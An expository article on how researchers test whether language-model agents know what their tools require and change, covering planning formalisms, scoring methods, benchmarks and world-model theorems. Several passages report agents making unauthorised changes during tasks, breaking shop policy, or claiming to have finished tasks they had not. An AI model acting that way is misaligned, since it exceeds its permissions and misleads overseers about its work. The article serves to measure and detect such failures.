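# Testing whether language-model agents know what their tools require and change

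## What a tool requires, what it changes, and what it means to know this

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses other software to carry out tasks, such as moving a meeting, paying an invoice or correcting a file. It does this by calling tools, which are functions each presented to it with a name, a description and a list of arguments. Many tools work only under certain conditions, and many change things that later calls depend on. A payment tool may refuse an invoice that nobody has approved, and a booking tool may use up the last seat. To avoid putting real accounts at risk, researchers build simulated environments to test whether an agent knows these conditions and changes, or can learn them.

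An agent's language model can only produce text, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains. To use a tool, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs the function and returns the result as text. The model then writes another call or a final answer. The harness also keeps the agent's memory of earlier steps. So when the model makes a call, it can draw only on its training and the text in front of it, including the results of earlier calls.

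### What a schema leaves out

Part of that text is a description of each tool in a standard form, or schema. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, and the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists the fields of a tool definition: a name, a display title, a description in ordinary language, icons, a schema for the inputs, a schema for the outputs, and annotations about behaviour. A tool for sending a record to a client might look like this:

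```json
{
  "name": "send",
  "description": "Send a record to the client.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "record_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["record_id"]
  }
}
```

A model can write a correct call from this, but it cannot tell whether the record has to be open, whether someone must approve it first, or whether sending closes it. Developers can put this information in the description, and the protocol's guidance recommends doing so in at least one case: if shopping baskets expire after a day of inactivity, the description of the tool that creates them should mention it. But the definition has no field for conditions or changes, so they appear only if the developer takes care to include them. *From Docs to Descriptions (2026)* examined more than 10,000 servers (programs that offer tools through the protocol) and found pervasive defects in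 their descriptions.

The four yes-or-no annotations come closest to filling the gap. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside a closed system. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) stress that these are hints, not guarantees, and that client software must distrust them unless it trusts the server. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry and found that 26.0% had none of the four annotations. The share rises to 47.2% without a single publisher that accounts for 45.0% of the tools and always fills in all four. Even a full set would be coarse, since a "destructive" flag on an editing tool does not show that what it destroys is an approval.

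A call can therefore fit its tool's schema and still fail. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, separate interface validity, where the arguments fit the schema, from execution validity, where the conditions for running the call hold. For example, a file path can be a valid string even if no file exists there. The protocol similarly separates errors caused by malformed requests from those that occur when a well-formed request fails while running, such as a flight search for a date in the past. The harness should pass the second kind to the model so that it can try again. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, call the missing information a contract, which lists what a tool requires and produces, along with a risk label and, optionally, a cost.

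### States, preconditions and effects

Research on automated planning had terms for what a tool requires and changes long before language models existed. The *state* is everything true of the environment at a given moment that a tool can read or change. In the simplest treatment, it is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set counts as false. A *precondition* is a fact that must hold in the state for a tool call to succeed. An *effect* is a fact that a successful call makes true or false.

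Each tool call $a$ then comes with three sets of facts: its preconditions $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, the facts it adds, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, and the facts it deletes, $\mathrm{del}(a)$. In a state $s$ the call can go ahead if every precondition is in $s$, that is, if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$. The next state is $s$ minus the deleted facts plus the added facts:

$$T(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

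$T$ is the *transition function*, and the rules it expresses are also called the *state dynamics*. A *goal* is a set of facts that somebody wants to be true. A *plan* is a sequence of tool calls that leads from the starting state to a state containing all the goal facts, where each call's preconditions hold when the call is made.

This is the STRIPS rule, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe in *STRIPS*. They designed the program for a robot that had to push boxes and find its way between rooms. Each action has a name, parameters, preconditions, and effects, which are split into an "add list" and a "delete list". Anything on neither list stays as it was. An earlier system by Green instead needed explicit statements about everything an action left alone, for instance that boxes do not move when the robot does. (The original STRIPS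 wrote its facts in predicate logic and used a theorem prover to check preconditions; plain sets are a simplification.) Nilsson and Fikes also kept the description of an action, which the planner reasons with, separate from the routine that moves the robot. An agent's beliefs about a tool are likewise separate from what the tool's code does.

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, turned this way of writing actions into a shared notation. A committee led by Drew McDermott of Yale produced it for a 1998 planning competition so that researchers could compare planning programs on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) set out its syntax in *PDDL*. McDermott (2000) reports in *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* that five systems took part, all working within the STRIPS framework with slight extensions. A PDDL problem has two files. The domain file defines the actions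 and the kinds of facts, and the task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

### A record with three tools

Suppose an agent works on a single record and has three tools.

| Tool | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | open | edited | approved |
| approve | open | approved | nothing |
| send | open, approved | sent | open |

In PDDL the first row looks like this, with `?r` standing for any record:

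```
(:action edit
  :parameters (?r)
  :precondition (open ?r)
  :effect (and (edited ?r) (not (approved ?r))))
```

The record's starting state is {open, approved}. The goal is {edited, sent}, because the client should receive a corrected record.

The obvious plan is *edit, send*. The record is open, so *edit* runs. It adds "edited" and deletes "approved", which leaves {open, edited}. The call to *send* then fails because it requires both "open" and "approved".

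The record starts out approved, so an agent might try to use the approval while it lasts by calling *send* and then *edit*. Both preconditions of *send* hold, so the first call succeeds and leaves the state {approved, sent}. The second call fails because *edit* needs the record open and sending has closed it.

The sequence *edit, approve, send* works. After *edit*, the state is {open, edited}. *Approve* requires only "open" and changes the state to {open, approved, edited}. Both preconditions of *send* now hold, and the final state is {approved, edited, sent}, which contains the goal. *Approve* is needed only because *edit* removes the record's original approval. The request does not indicate that this step is needed, since the goal does not mention approval and the record was already approved at the start.

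The two failures differ in whether the agent can recover. After *edit, send*, the agent can still call *approve*, try again and finish. After *send, edit*, it is stuck because no tool reopens the record. The mistake was calling *send* first, which returned no error. This is a *latent failure*, an error that violates no precondition when made and shows its harm only later. A *side effect*, by contrast, is a change of state that the task neither required nor allowed. For example, if the agent had approved some other record along the way, it could still achieve the goal, but the side effect would remain.

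A program that stores the set of facts and applies the table to each call would be a *simulator*, which stands in for the real environment. The agent usually sees only the results of its calls, not the set of facts, and *edit* might return only "Saved". An agent that knows the rule can work out that the approval is gone, but one that doesn't has to check, if any tool lets it. *Callability Is Not Operability (2026)* makes the general point that when two states require different actions but look identical through the interface, more reasoning alone cannot guarantee the right choice.

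An agent's *world model* is its ability to predict the state dynamics, whether it writes the predictions out or only shows them in its behaviour. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PLANET*, note that the term sometimes refers to the model of state transitions itself, which they write in a more general form as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action. The record has no such uncertainty, since each permitted call has exactly one outcome.

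Real tools are harder to describe than the record suggests, partly because it isn't always clear what belongs in the state. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, class sending an email as destructive even though the mailbox only gains a message, because the recipients have read it and nobody can undo that. A simulator that models only the mailbox would miss this. The list of preconditions also has no natural end. In John McCarthy's example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can think of further requirements. In a simulator, the list is complete because the programmer wrote it. The caller of a real tool may also never learn the outcome. Trofimov and Novikov describe a payment that goes through but whose acknowledgement is lost, so the software pays the invoice again.

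### Four ways to know a tool

An agent that produces the correct sequence *edit, approve, send* has in some sense shown that it knows its tools. "Knows" could mean at least four things here, and we can't determine which from the sequence alone.

The agent may be following rules stated in its prompt. If the prompt contains the table above, the agent only has to work out the consequences and need not have met these tools before. To test this ability, an experimenter supplies every rule and checks the resulting plan mechanically. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models the PDDL domain and task files and ran each plan through a validation program. Ignorance of the rules cannot explain a failure in such a test, but a success is no evidence that the model would have known the rules without the prompt. Familiar names can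 still help the model, so experimenters often add *obfuscation*, which replaces meaningful names with arbitrary ones and leaves the rules unchanged. In the 2025 study, obfuscation lowered the scores of the leading models, some far more than others.

The prompt may also give no rules, leaving the agent to guess them from familiar names. "Send" and "approve" are ordinary office words, and a model trained on a lot of text about offices could well infer that approval comes before sending. To measure how much can be inferred from names alone, Babu and Iyer gave several models only a tool's name and asked for its preconditions and effects. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed, and is 1 for a perfect answer. The average was 0.77 for preconditions and 0.86 for effects. When the models also saw the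 description and schema, the average rose to 0.99 for preconditions but fell to 0.80 for effects.

Those numbers probably overstate how much tool names and schemas reveal about real software. The 100 tools were synthetic, and many of their preconditions only required having some identifier, which is clear from the list of arguments. A precondition such as "the record must be approved" would not be clear from that list. Part of the loss on effects also came from differences in wording. Several models answered that a calendar search produces a list of events, while the answer key gave the identifier of one event.

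Tools whose rules go against their names can expose guessing. For example, two versions of *edit* can share a name and schema, but one cancels the approval and the other leaves it in place. Real systems could reasonably do either. An agent that sees only the name cannot tell the two versions apart, so if it makes the same guess for both, it will be wrong about one of them.

A third possibility is discovery by acting, in which the agent starts without knowing the rules and learns them from the results of its calls. Babu and Iyer explain that comparing the state before and after a successful call reveals effects, and that failed calls can suggest missing preconditions. Their own experiments used mainly successful calls, so they provide little evidence about learning from failures. Preconditions are harder to learn than effects. Suppose *send* succeeds once, in {open, approved}. It may need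 both facts, either one, or neither. If it then fails in {open, edited}, being open is evidently not enough, but the agent still cannot tell whether *send* needs approval alone or approval and an open record. Trying *send* on a record that is approved and closed would settle this. Specific error messages, such as "this record needs approval" rather than "request failed", can greatly shorten the search by stating the rule. A test of discovery has to hide the rules, use names that don't reveal them, and track whether the agent's later calls improve on its earlier ones. It also helps if the simulator can be reset, because some calls, including *send*, use up the record.

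Finally, training may have put the knowledge in the model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. An agent that has practised on these three tools a thousand times can produce the right sequence with no rules in the prompt and no trial and error. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models on simulated office tools, where one rule was to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. A model that never saw the labels marking which tools were irreversible attached the habit to the tools' names, and lost much of it on shopping tools it had not trained on. Scores on the practised tools would not have revealed this. A test of trained knowledge therefore needs tools that are new to the agent, and preferably also old names with new rules. If a developer changes what *edit* does to an approval, the weights of a model that learned the earlier version stay the same.

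## How success is scored

To test how well an agent understands its tools, an experimenter has to score the agent's calls or its statements about the tools. The measures in use give different results even for the record with three tools. The table shows how six runs score on five of these measures. Each run starts with the record open and approved, and the goal is for it to be edited and sent.

| Run | Valid plan? | Calls that ran | Goal reached? | Matches *edit, approve, send*? | Unauthorised change? |
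|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit, approve, send | yes | 3 of 3 | yes | yes | no |
| edit, send | no | 1 of 2 | no | no | no |
| send, edit | no | 1 of 2 | no | no | no |
| edit, send (refused), approve, send | no | 3 of 4 | yes | no | no |
| approve, edit, approve, send | yes | 4 of 4 | yes | no | no |
| edit, approve, send, approve another record | yes | 4 of 4 | yes | no | yes |

### Running the calls

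A plan validator is a program that checks a plan by applying the transition rule to each call in order. It rejects the plan if any call's preconditions are unmet or if the final state lacks a goal fact. For example, it would reject *edit, send* because "approved" is false at the second call. The usual validator for PDDL is VAL, which Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox developed for planning competitions.

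A validator such as VAL accepts any plan that works, including ones the experimenter never thought of. It only passes or fails a plan, so *edit, send*, which is missing one call, scores the same as a nonsensical plan. It also passes *approve, edit, approve, send*, even though the first call is unnecessary. It checks plans against the PDDL file rather than the real tool, so if the file omits that editing cancels the approval, VAL will accept *edit, send*.

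Scoring a plan by its share of executable steps gives partial credit. *Edit, send* and *send, edit* both score one half, although an agent can recover from the first but not the second. A plan that calls *approve* ten times scores 100% even though it achieves nothing. The score also depends on how refused calls are handled. In *edit, send, approve, send*, three of the four calls run if the simulator skips the refused one and continues, but only one counts if scoring stops at the first failure.

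A final-state check ignores the route and looks only at where the agent ended up. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, used a strict form of it for simulated customer service in a shop and an airline. The final database must be identical to the one correct database, and the agent's messages must contain any information the customer needed:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0,1\}$$

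This check requires the whole database to match, so it would fail the agent that approved another record. A check of the goal facts alone would miss that error. The drawback is that every task must have exactly one acceptable outcome. To look for ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with an agent and examined the tasks with low success rates.

Even an exact match of final states is weak evidence of foresight. Suppose an agent edits the record, calls *send*, reads the error, calls *approve* and sends again. It finishes in the same state as an agent that approved the edited record before sending it, but it needed the error message to get there. To measure foresight, the experimenter has to count failed calls too, for instance by reporting how often the agent reaches the goal without a refused call. In a test of discovery, a refused call may be a sensible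 experiment, so the experimenter needs to check whether the agent repeats the mistake. A run without refusals doesn't prove knowledge either, because an agent that calls *approve* before every *send* out of habit will get this task right without knowing what *edit* does to an approval.

The check can also miss harm done during a run. If a fourth tool, *reopen*, makes a sent record open again, an agent can run *send, reopen, edit, approve, send*. The final state is {approved, edited, sent}, the same as for the correct plan, but the client has already received the uncorrected record. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can similarly pass after processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. The final state also doesn't show where a failed run went wrong, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out.

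### Comparing the calls with a reference

Another approach is to compare the agent's calls with a sequence that the experimenter knows is correct. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports whether the agent's sequence matches exactly, whether it includes the required tools in the right order, and whether the arguments are correct. This can reveal faults that don't change the state, such as looking up an order again instead of reading the policy.

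Scoring by exact match rejects good solutions, because most tasks have more than one. Suppose an agent must correct two records, and each must be edited, approved and sent in that order. The six calls can be interleaved in $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways, all valid and equally short, but an exact match accepts only one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the same objection to grading programs by their resemblance to a model answer. Wrong programs often resembled the answer more closely than correct ones did, so the paper graded programs by running them on tests instead.

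In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that the task's own checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have skipped a step that mattered, but the rule flags harmless variations in the same way.

Some scoring methods loosen the match. He and colleagues treat calls that don't depend on each other as an unordered set, and they removed tools that duplicated one another. *T1-Bench* (2026) requires every reference call, with the right arguments and outputs, but doesn't fail a run for extra calls. That rule would pass both *approve, edit, approve, send* and the run that approves another record. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people mapped out all the evidence an agent might legitimately need for each of 191 tasks. An agent earns credit for calls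 that obtain this evidence and for preparatory calls that make them possible.

### Checking for side effects

A check for side effects needs a list of what the agent was allowed to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) sets one out for each of 201 tasks with simulated email, calendars and support tickets. The checker extracts every successful change, or write, from the record of the run and subtracts the authorised ones:

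$$\text{unauthorised writes} = \mathrm{set}(W) \setminus A$$

Here $W$ is the sequence of successful writes and $A$ is the set of authorised writes, which includes some routine bookkeeping. Any write in $W$ that is not in $A$ counts as a side effect. A separate check replays the writes from the starting state to see whether the agent met the goal. Of the runs that met it, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised write. When the request is ambiguous, no write is authorised until the agent asks for clarification.

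This catches the extra approval in the last row of the table but is less effective against the premature *send*. The formula uses a set, so two identical writes count once, and sending this record is authorised. The checker would therefore flag *send, reopen, edit, approve, send* only if *reopen* was not allowed. It also ignores failed calls, so it would not flag an agent that tried to delete a mailbox and got an error.

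Choosing the authorised set also takes judgement. The correct plan for the record requires the agent to approve its own edit, which would be routine in some offices but would defeat the purpose of approvals in others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes its boundary as a default that others can inspect, not a universally correct one.

### Scoring stated rules

If the agent states a tool's preconditions or effects, the experimenter can score its list against an answer key by F1, as Babu and Iyer did. The two shares that F1 combines are called precision (how much of the list is correct) and recall (how much of the key it covers):

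$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

*Send* has two preconditions, "open" and "approved". A model that lists only "approved" has a precision of 1, because its one item is correct, and a recall of 0.5, because it found one of two. Its F1 is $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 / 1.5 \approx 0.67$. A model that lists "open", "approved" and "edited" has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. The second model scores higher, even though its answer wrongly implies that an unedited record can't be sent. F1 does not distinguish between missing preconditions, which lead to refused calls, and invented ones, which lead to wasted steps or to giving up on a task that is possible.

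A high average can also hide an error that makes a plan fail. Suppose a model correctly identifies every effect of the three tools except that *edit* removes the approval. Its F1 on effects is 0.67 for *edit* and 1 for each of the others, an average of 0.89. But a planner using its answers would choose *edit, send*, which would fail. A model may also state a rule correctly and then break it when acting, so a score for stated rules cannot replace a test of behaviour.

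### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose an experimenter runs each task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. Three measures summarise the results, each averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass@1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{n}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

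Pass@1 is the average success rate. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all of them do. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator of pass@k for computer programs. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be reliable.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task, and $k$ is 3. There are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ ways to pick three of the runs, and $\binom{7}{3} = 35$ of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29. Only one selection contains all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 0.99. Pass@1 is 0.7. Cubing 0.7 gives 0.34 for pass^3, which is too high because it allows the same successful run to be picked more than once. Chen and colleagues show that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k, $1 - (1 - \hat{p})^k$, is also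 biased.

Pass@k makes sense for a program because you can test many versions and keep the one that works. It is less suitable for tools that change things, because a later success doesn't undo an earlier mistake such as sending a client the wrong record. The best amount of randomness can also depend on k. For a small version of the Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that low randomness was best for pass@1 and high randomness for pass@100, where variety helps because only one attempt has to succeed.

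Pass^k can show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread across all of them. For example, two agents could both have a pass@1 of 0.5. If the first always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass^3 is 0.5. If the second has an even chance on every task, its pass^3 is about 0.13. The first may lack a rule that the failed tasks depend on, whereas the second can find the right calls for every task, but not reliably. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures this consistency by dividing pass^k by pass@1, which here gives 1 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

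Current models fall between these extremes. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use that requires exact changes of state, the best model was Kimi-K3, with a pass@3 of 87.62%, an average of 73.79% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. It therefore succeeded in all three attempts on about 59% of tasks, in one or two on about 29%, and in none on about 12%. If every task had been equally hard for it, the same average would have given a pass^3 of only about 40%. Even a perfect pass^k is not evidence of foresight, because an agent that runs into the same refusal and recovers from it in every attempt will score 100%.

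### Tasks with no valid plan

An agent that knows its tools should be able to tell when a task is impossible. If the *approve* tool is missing, no plan achieves the goal for the record, because *edit* removes the only approval and *send* closes the record to later edits. The request does not indicate that the task is impossible. A validator would reject every plan the agent proposed, but those rejections would not show that no valid plan exists. The experimenter has to establish that separately, by an exhaustive search or from how the task was built, and give the agent a way to report that a task is impossible.

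*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tests agents on the crafting screen from the game Minecraft. The agent gets an inventory and a target item, and it can move items between slots or smelt them. A craft works only if the right ingredients are in the grid, often in the right positions, so each recipe is a set of preconditions. A conventional planner confirmed that the solvable tasks had solutions of at most 30 steps, and its plans are the standard for judging the length of the agent's. In 20% of the tasks, the researchers removed key materials from the inventory. The agent passes these only by issuing the action "impossible", which ends the run.

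An agent that can declare a task impossible may also give up on a solvable one, so Dagan and colleagues report an F1 score for the action. Precision is the share of "impossible" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of impossible tasks the agent identified. An agent that declared every task impossible would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. Of the 2024 models they tested, Llama 70B scored 0.64, GPT-4o mini 0.42 and Llama 8B 0.32, so the smallest did no better than an agent that always gives up. Llama 8B's overall success rate fell from 0.30 to 0.18 when the action became available. A version of Llama 8B trained on the planner's solutions, which never contained the action, never used it.

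*Plancraft* also gives a rough measure of how much failure came from not knowing the rules. When the agents could look up the exact recipe for an item, Llama 70B's success rate rose from 0.22 to 0.53 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.12 to 0.27. Both still failed often, even with access to these preconditions.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 unsolvable tasks among its 4,209 cases. The researchers made them unsolvable by adding contradictory constraints or by withholding information, tools or an image. An agent passes by refusing the task or, where information is missing, by asking for it. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints and 75% of those with missing tools, but passed only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the tasks with missing tools.

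These rates are harder to interpret than the F1 score in *Plancraft*, because an agent that refused everything would score 100% on the unsolvable cases and show its poor judgement only on the solvable ones. The tasks also contain hints. When the researchers removed a tool, they added a sentence to the request insisting on that kind of tool, for instance that a count must come from a verified counting tool and not from a visual estimate. An agent can notice that the tool is missing by comparing the request with the list of tools. The record without *approve* is harder, because the agent has to work out what *edit* and *send* do to the state.

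### When a language model is the judge

For the solvable tasks, Sun and colleagues had agents write plans that were never executed. In one setting, the agent wrote the whole plan in advance. In the other, it predicted the next one to three steps from a partial record of a run. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, was given a reference solution and judged whether the plan would work, how serious its flaws were and which of six kinds of error it contained. The "logic error" category covers missing prerequisites and steps in an impossible order. Among 12 models, the share of whole plans judged correct ranged from 8.4% to 74.5%, and GPT-5 scored highest.

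This lets researchers test plans in fields that have no simulator. Judges can also accept unusual solutions, at least in principle. But the benchmark has no state and defines no preconditions or effects for its tools. If the description of *edit* doesn't mention approvals, a judge reading *edit, send* has no reason to object unless the reference solution reveals the problem. The judge and the agent may well make the same mistaken guess about how the tool works.

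Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 720 plans. The verdicts matched on 92.22% of plans, but on only 80.83% when the judge did not see the reference. The judge was slightly more lenient than the humans, giving ten of the 12 models a higher success rate. It agreed with the humans on 98.1% of correct plans that followed the reference and 92.6% of those that differed from it. The humans also read the plans without running them, so the agreement shows only that the judge is a good substitute for a careful reader, who may also be unaware of what a tool does.

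In a separate experiment, agents wrote a plan for each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and revised it once after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran both versions.

| Model | Plans judged correct, before and after revision | Average task reward when run, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
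| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Both scores rose for every model, so the judge's verdicts have some connection with results. But the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, while the reward rose by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the difference may arise because the critic's standards also determined the judged score. Before revision, the agents did better in practice than their plans suggested, probably because an agent can depart from a bad plan once a call fails. After revision, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its plans suggested. These averages don't show how often the judge was right about an individual plan.

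Judges also make mistakes about completed runs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people assessed 120 runs in desktop software. A program that inspected the state of the application agreed with them on 113, and a language model that read the agent's steps and looked at screenshots agreed on 95. Screenshots may not show the relevant change, for instance when an agent deletes an item from a database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists such invisible changes among the reasons judges mark successful runs as failures.

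The opposite error occurs when an agent says it has finished a task but hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell these false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions, and giving one of them the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632.

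A high rate of agreement can mislead when most cases have the same answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a mechanical rule on 1,917 runs. Both checked whether the tool results supported the agent's answer, not whether the agent had reached a goal. They agreed on 77.6% of the runs. But the rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and two graders passing answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. The 92.22% agreement in *Agent Planning Benchmark* is more informative, because the humans there passed a little over half of the plans, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half.

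## What success at planning proves in theory

Researchers have long disputed whether an agent that keeps reaching its goals needs a model of what its actions do. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act, look at the result and act again. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can meet a varied enough set of multi-step goals. An outsider could reconstruct how the environment works from such an agent's choices. A high planning score would therefore prove that an agent knows its tools if the tasks were varied enough in the right way, but the goals in the proof are quite unlike ordinary office tasks.

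### The theorem and its assumptions

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In state $s$, action $a$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

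A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Each sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step, or eventually. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest list, so "edit, then approve, then send" has depth 3.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\,\Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

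where the maximum is over every possible way of acting, $\pi$, and $\delta$ is the failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Such a condition is a regret bound, because regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best.

For any depth above 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$, the estimate is wrong by at most

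$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The limit on the error shrinks as the goals get deeper or the failure rate falls. For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent that does half as well as possible ($\delta = 0.5$), the error is at most 0.20 for goals of depth 21 and 0.06 for depth 201. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have an accurate model if it does no worse on very long goals. Rare outcomes are an exception, because the error can be large relative to their small probability, and an imperfect agent may never need to learn about them.

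### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose an agent has a messaging tool that delivers 70% of messages, and an experimenter wants to find out whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

- take action X first, then send ten messages of which at most $k$ arrive;
- take action Y first, then send ten messages of which more than $k$ arrive.

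X and Y can be any two actions, since they only mark the agent's choice. The agent must choose before it sends any messages, so it can't wait to see how many arrive. After that, nothing it does can change the probability that each message arrives. Its best chance of success with X is the binomial probability that at most $k$ of ten messages arrive, and with Y it is the probability that more than $k$ do.

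The experimenter repeats this for each $k$ from 0 to 10 and records only the agent's first action. At $k = 6$, X offers a 35% chance of success and Y offers 65%. At $k = 7$, X offers 62% and Y offers 38%. An optimal agent therefore switches from Y to X at 7, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. More messages narrow the range. (Ten messages make a goal of depth 21, because each one involves two sub-goals and the opening action is another.)

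Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. The agent needs to be competent only at the goals the procedure uses. For each transition, there are about as many of these goals as there are attempts.

For a deterministic tool, such as the tools that act on the record, every probability is 0 or 1 and the error limit is zero. One of the two options is impossible, and any agent with a failure rate below 1 must avoid it. A single question is enough to test whether the agent knows what *edit* does to an approval. The agent can choose X and then edit the record with the goal that it is still approved afterwards, or choose Y and then edit it with the goal that it is no longer approved.

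Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit model, which the procedure had no access to, so the experiment tests the recovery method but doesn't provide evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

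### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only goals they can meet with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. If all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, so whatever the agent does is consistent with such an environment. For example, an agent that calls *send* to get an approved record sent could believe that *edit* and *approve* would also have sent it.

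An agent can succeed at one-step goals without a model, though it may still have one. Adding more one-call tasks to a benchmark would not change this, because the theorem already assumes perfect performance on all of them. Long tasks are also insufficient to show that an agent has a full model if they all serve the same purpose. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for a single reward function contains only part of the information about its environment.

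### Random choices and hidden states

Language-model agents are usually neither deterministic nor able to see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both cases. For randomised agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between X and Y would always do at least half as well as possible without knowing anything. The error limit is also looser. With 100 attempts at a transition of probability 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.25, it rises from 0.05 to 0.09.

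The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state. Only the first choice, between X and Y, requires knowledge. After that, the agent can act at random until it has happened to make the right call in the right state often enough, and it may succeed without realising. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the dynamics. For example, if every tool returns "Saved", an agent can meet the goal of getting that message without knowing anything about approvals. Checking the final database, as τ-bench does, avoids this weakness because it scores the true state.

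Acting at random is a good strategy only if delay and mistakes do no harm, which is rarely true of tools. The record also doesn't satisfy the original theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since no tool reopens it after sending. A simulator can get around this by resetting. Goyal and Yadav use resets in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* to repeat the same history and probe the agent again. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

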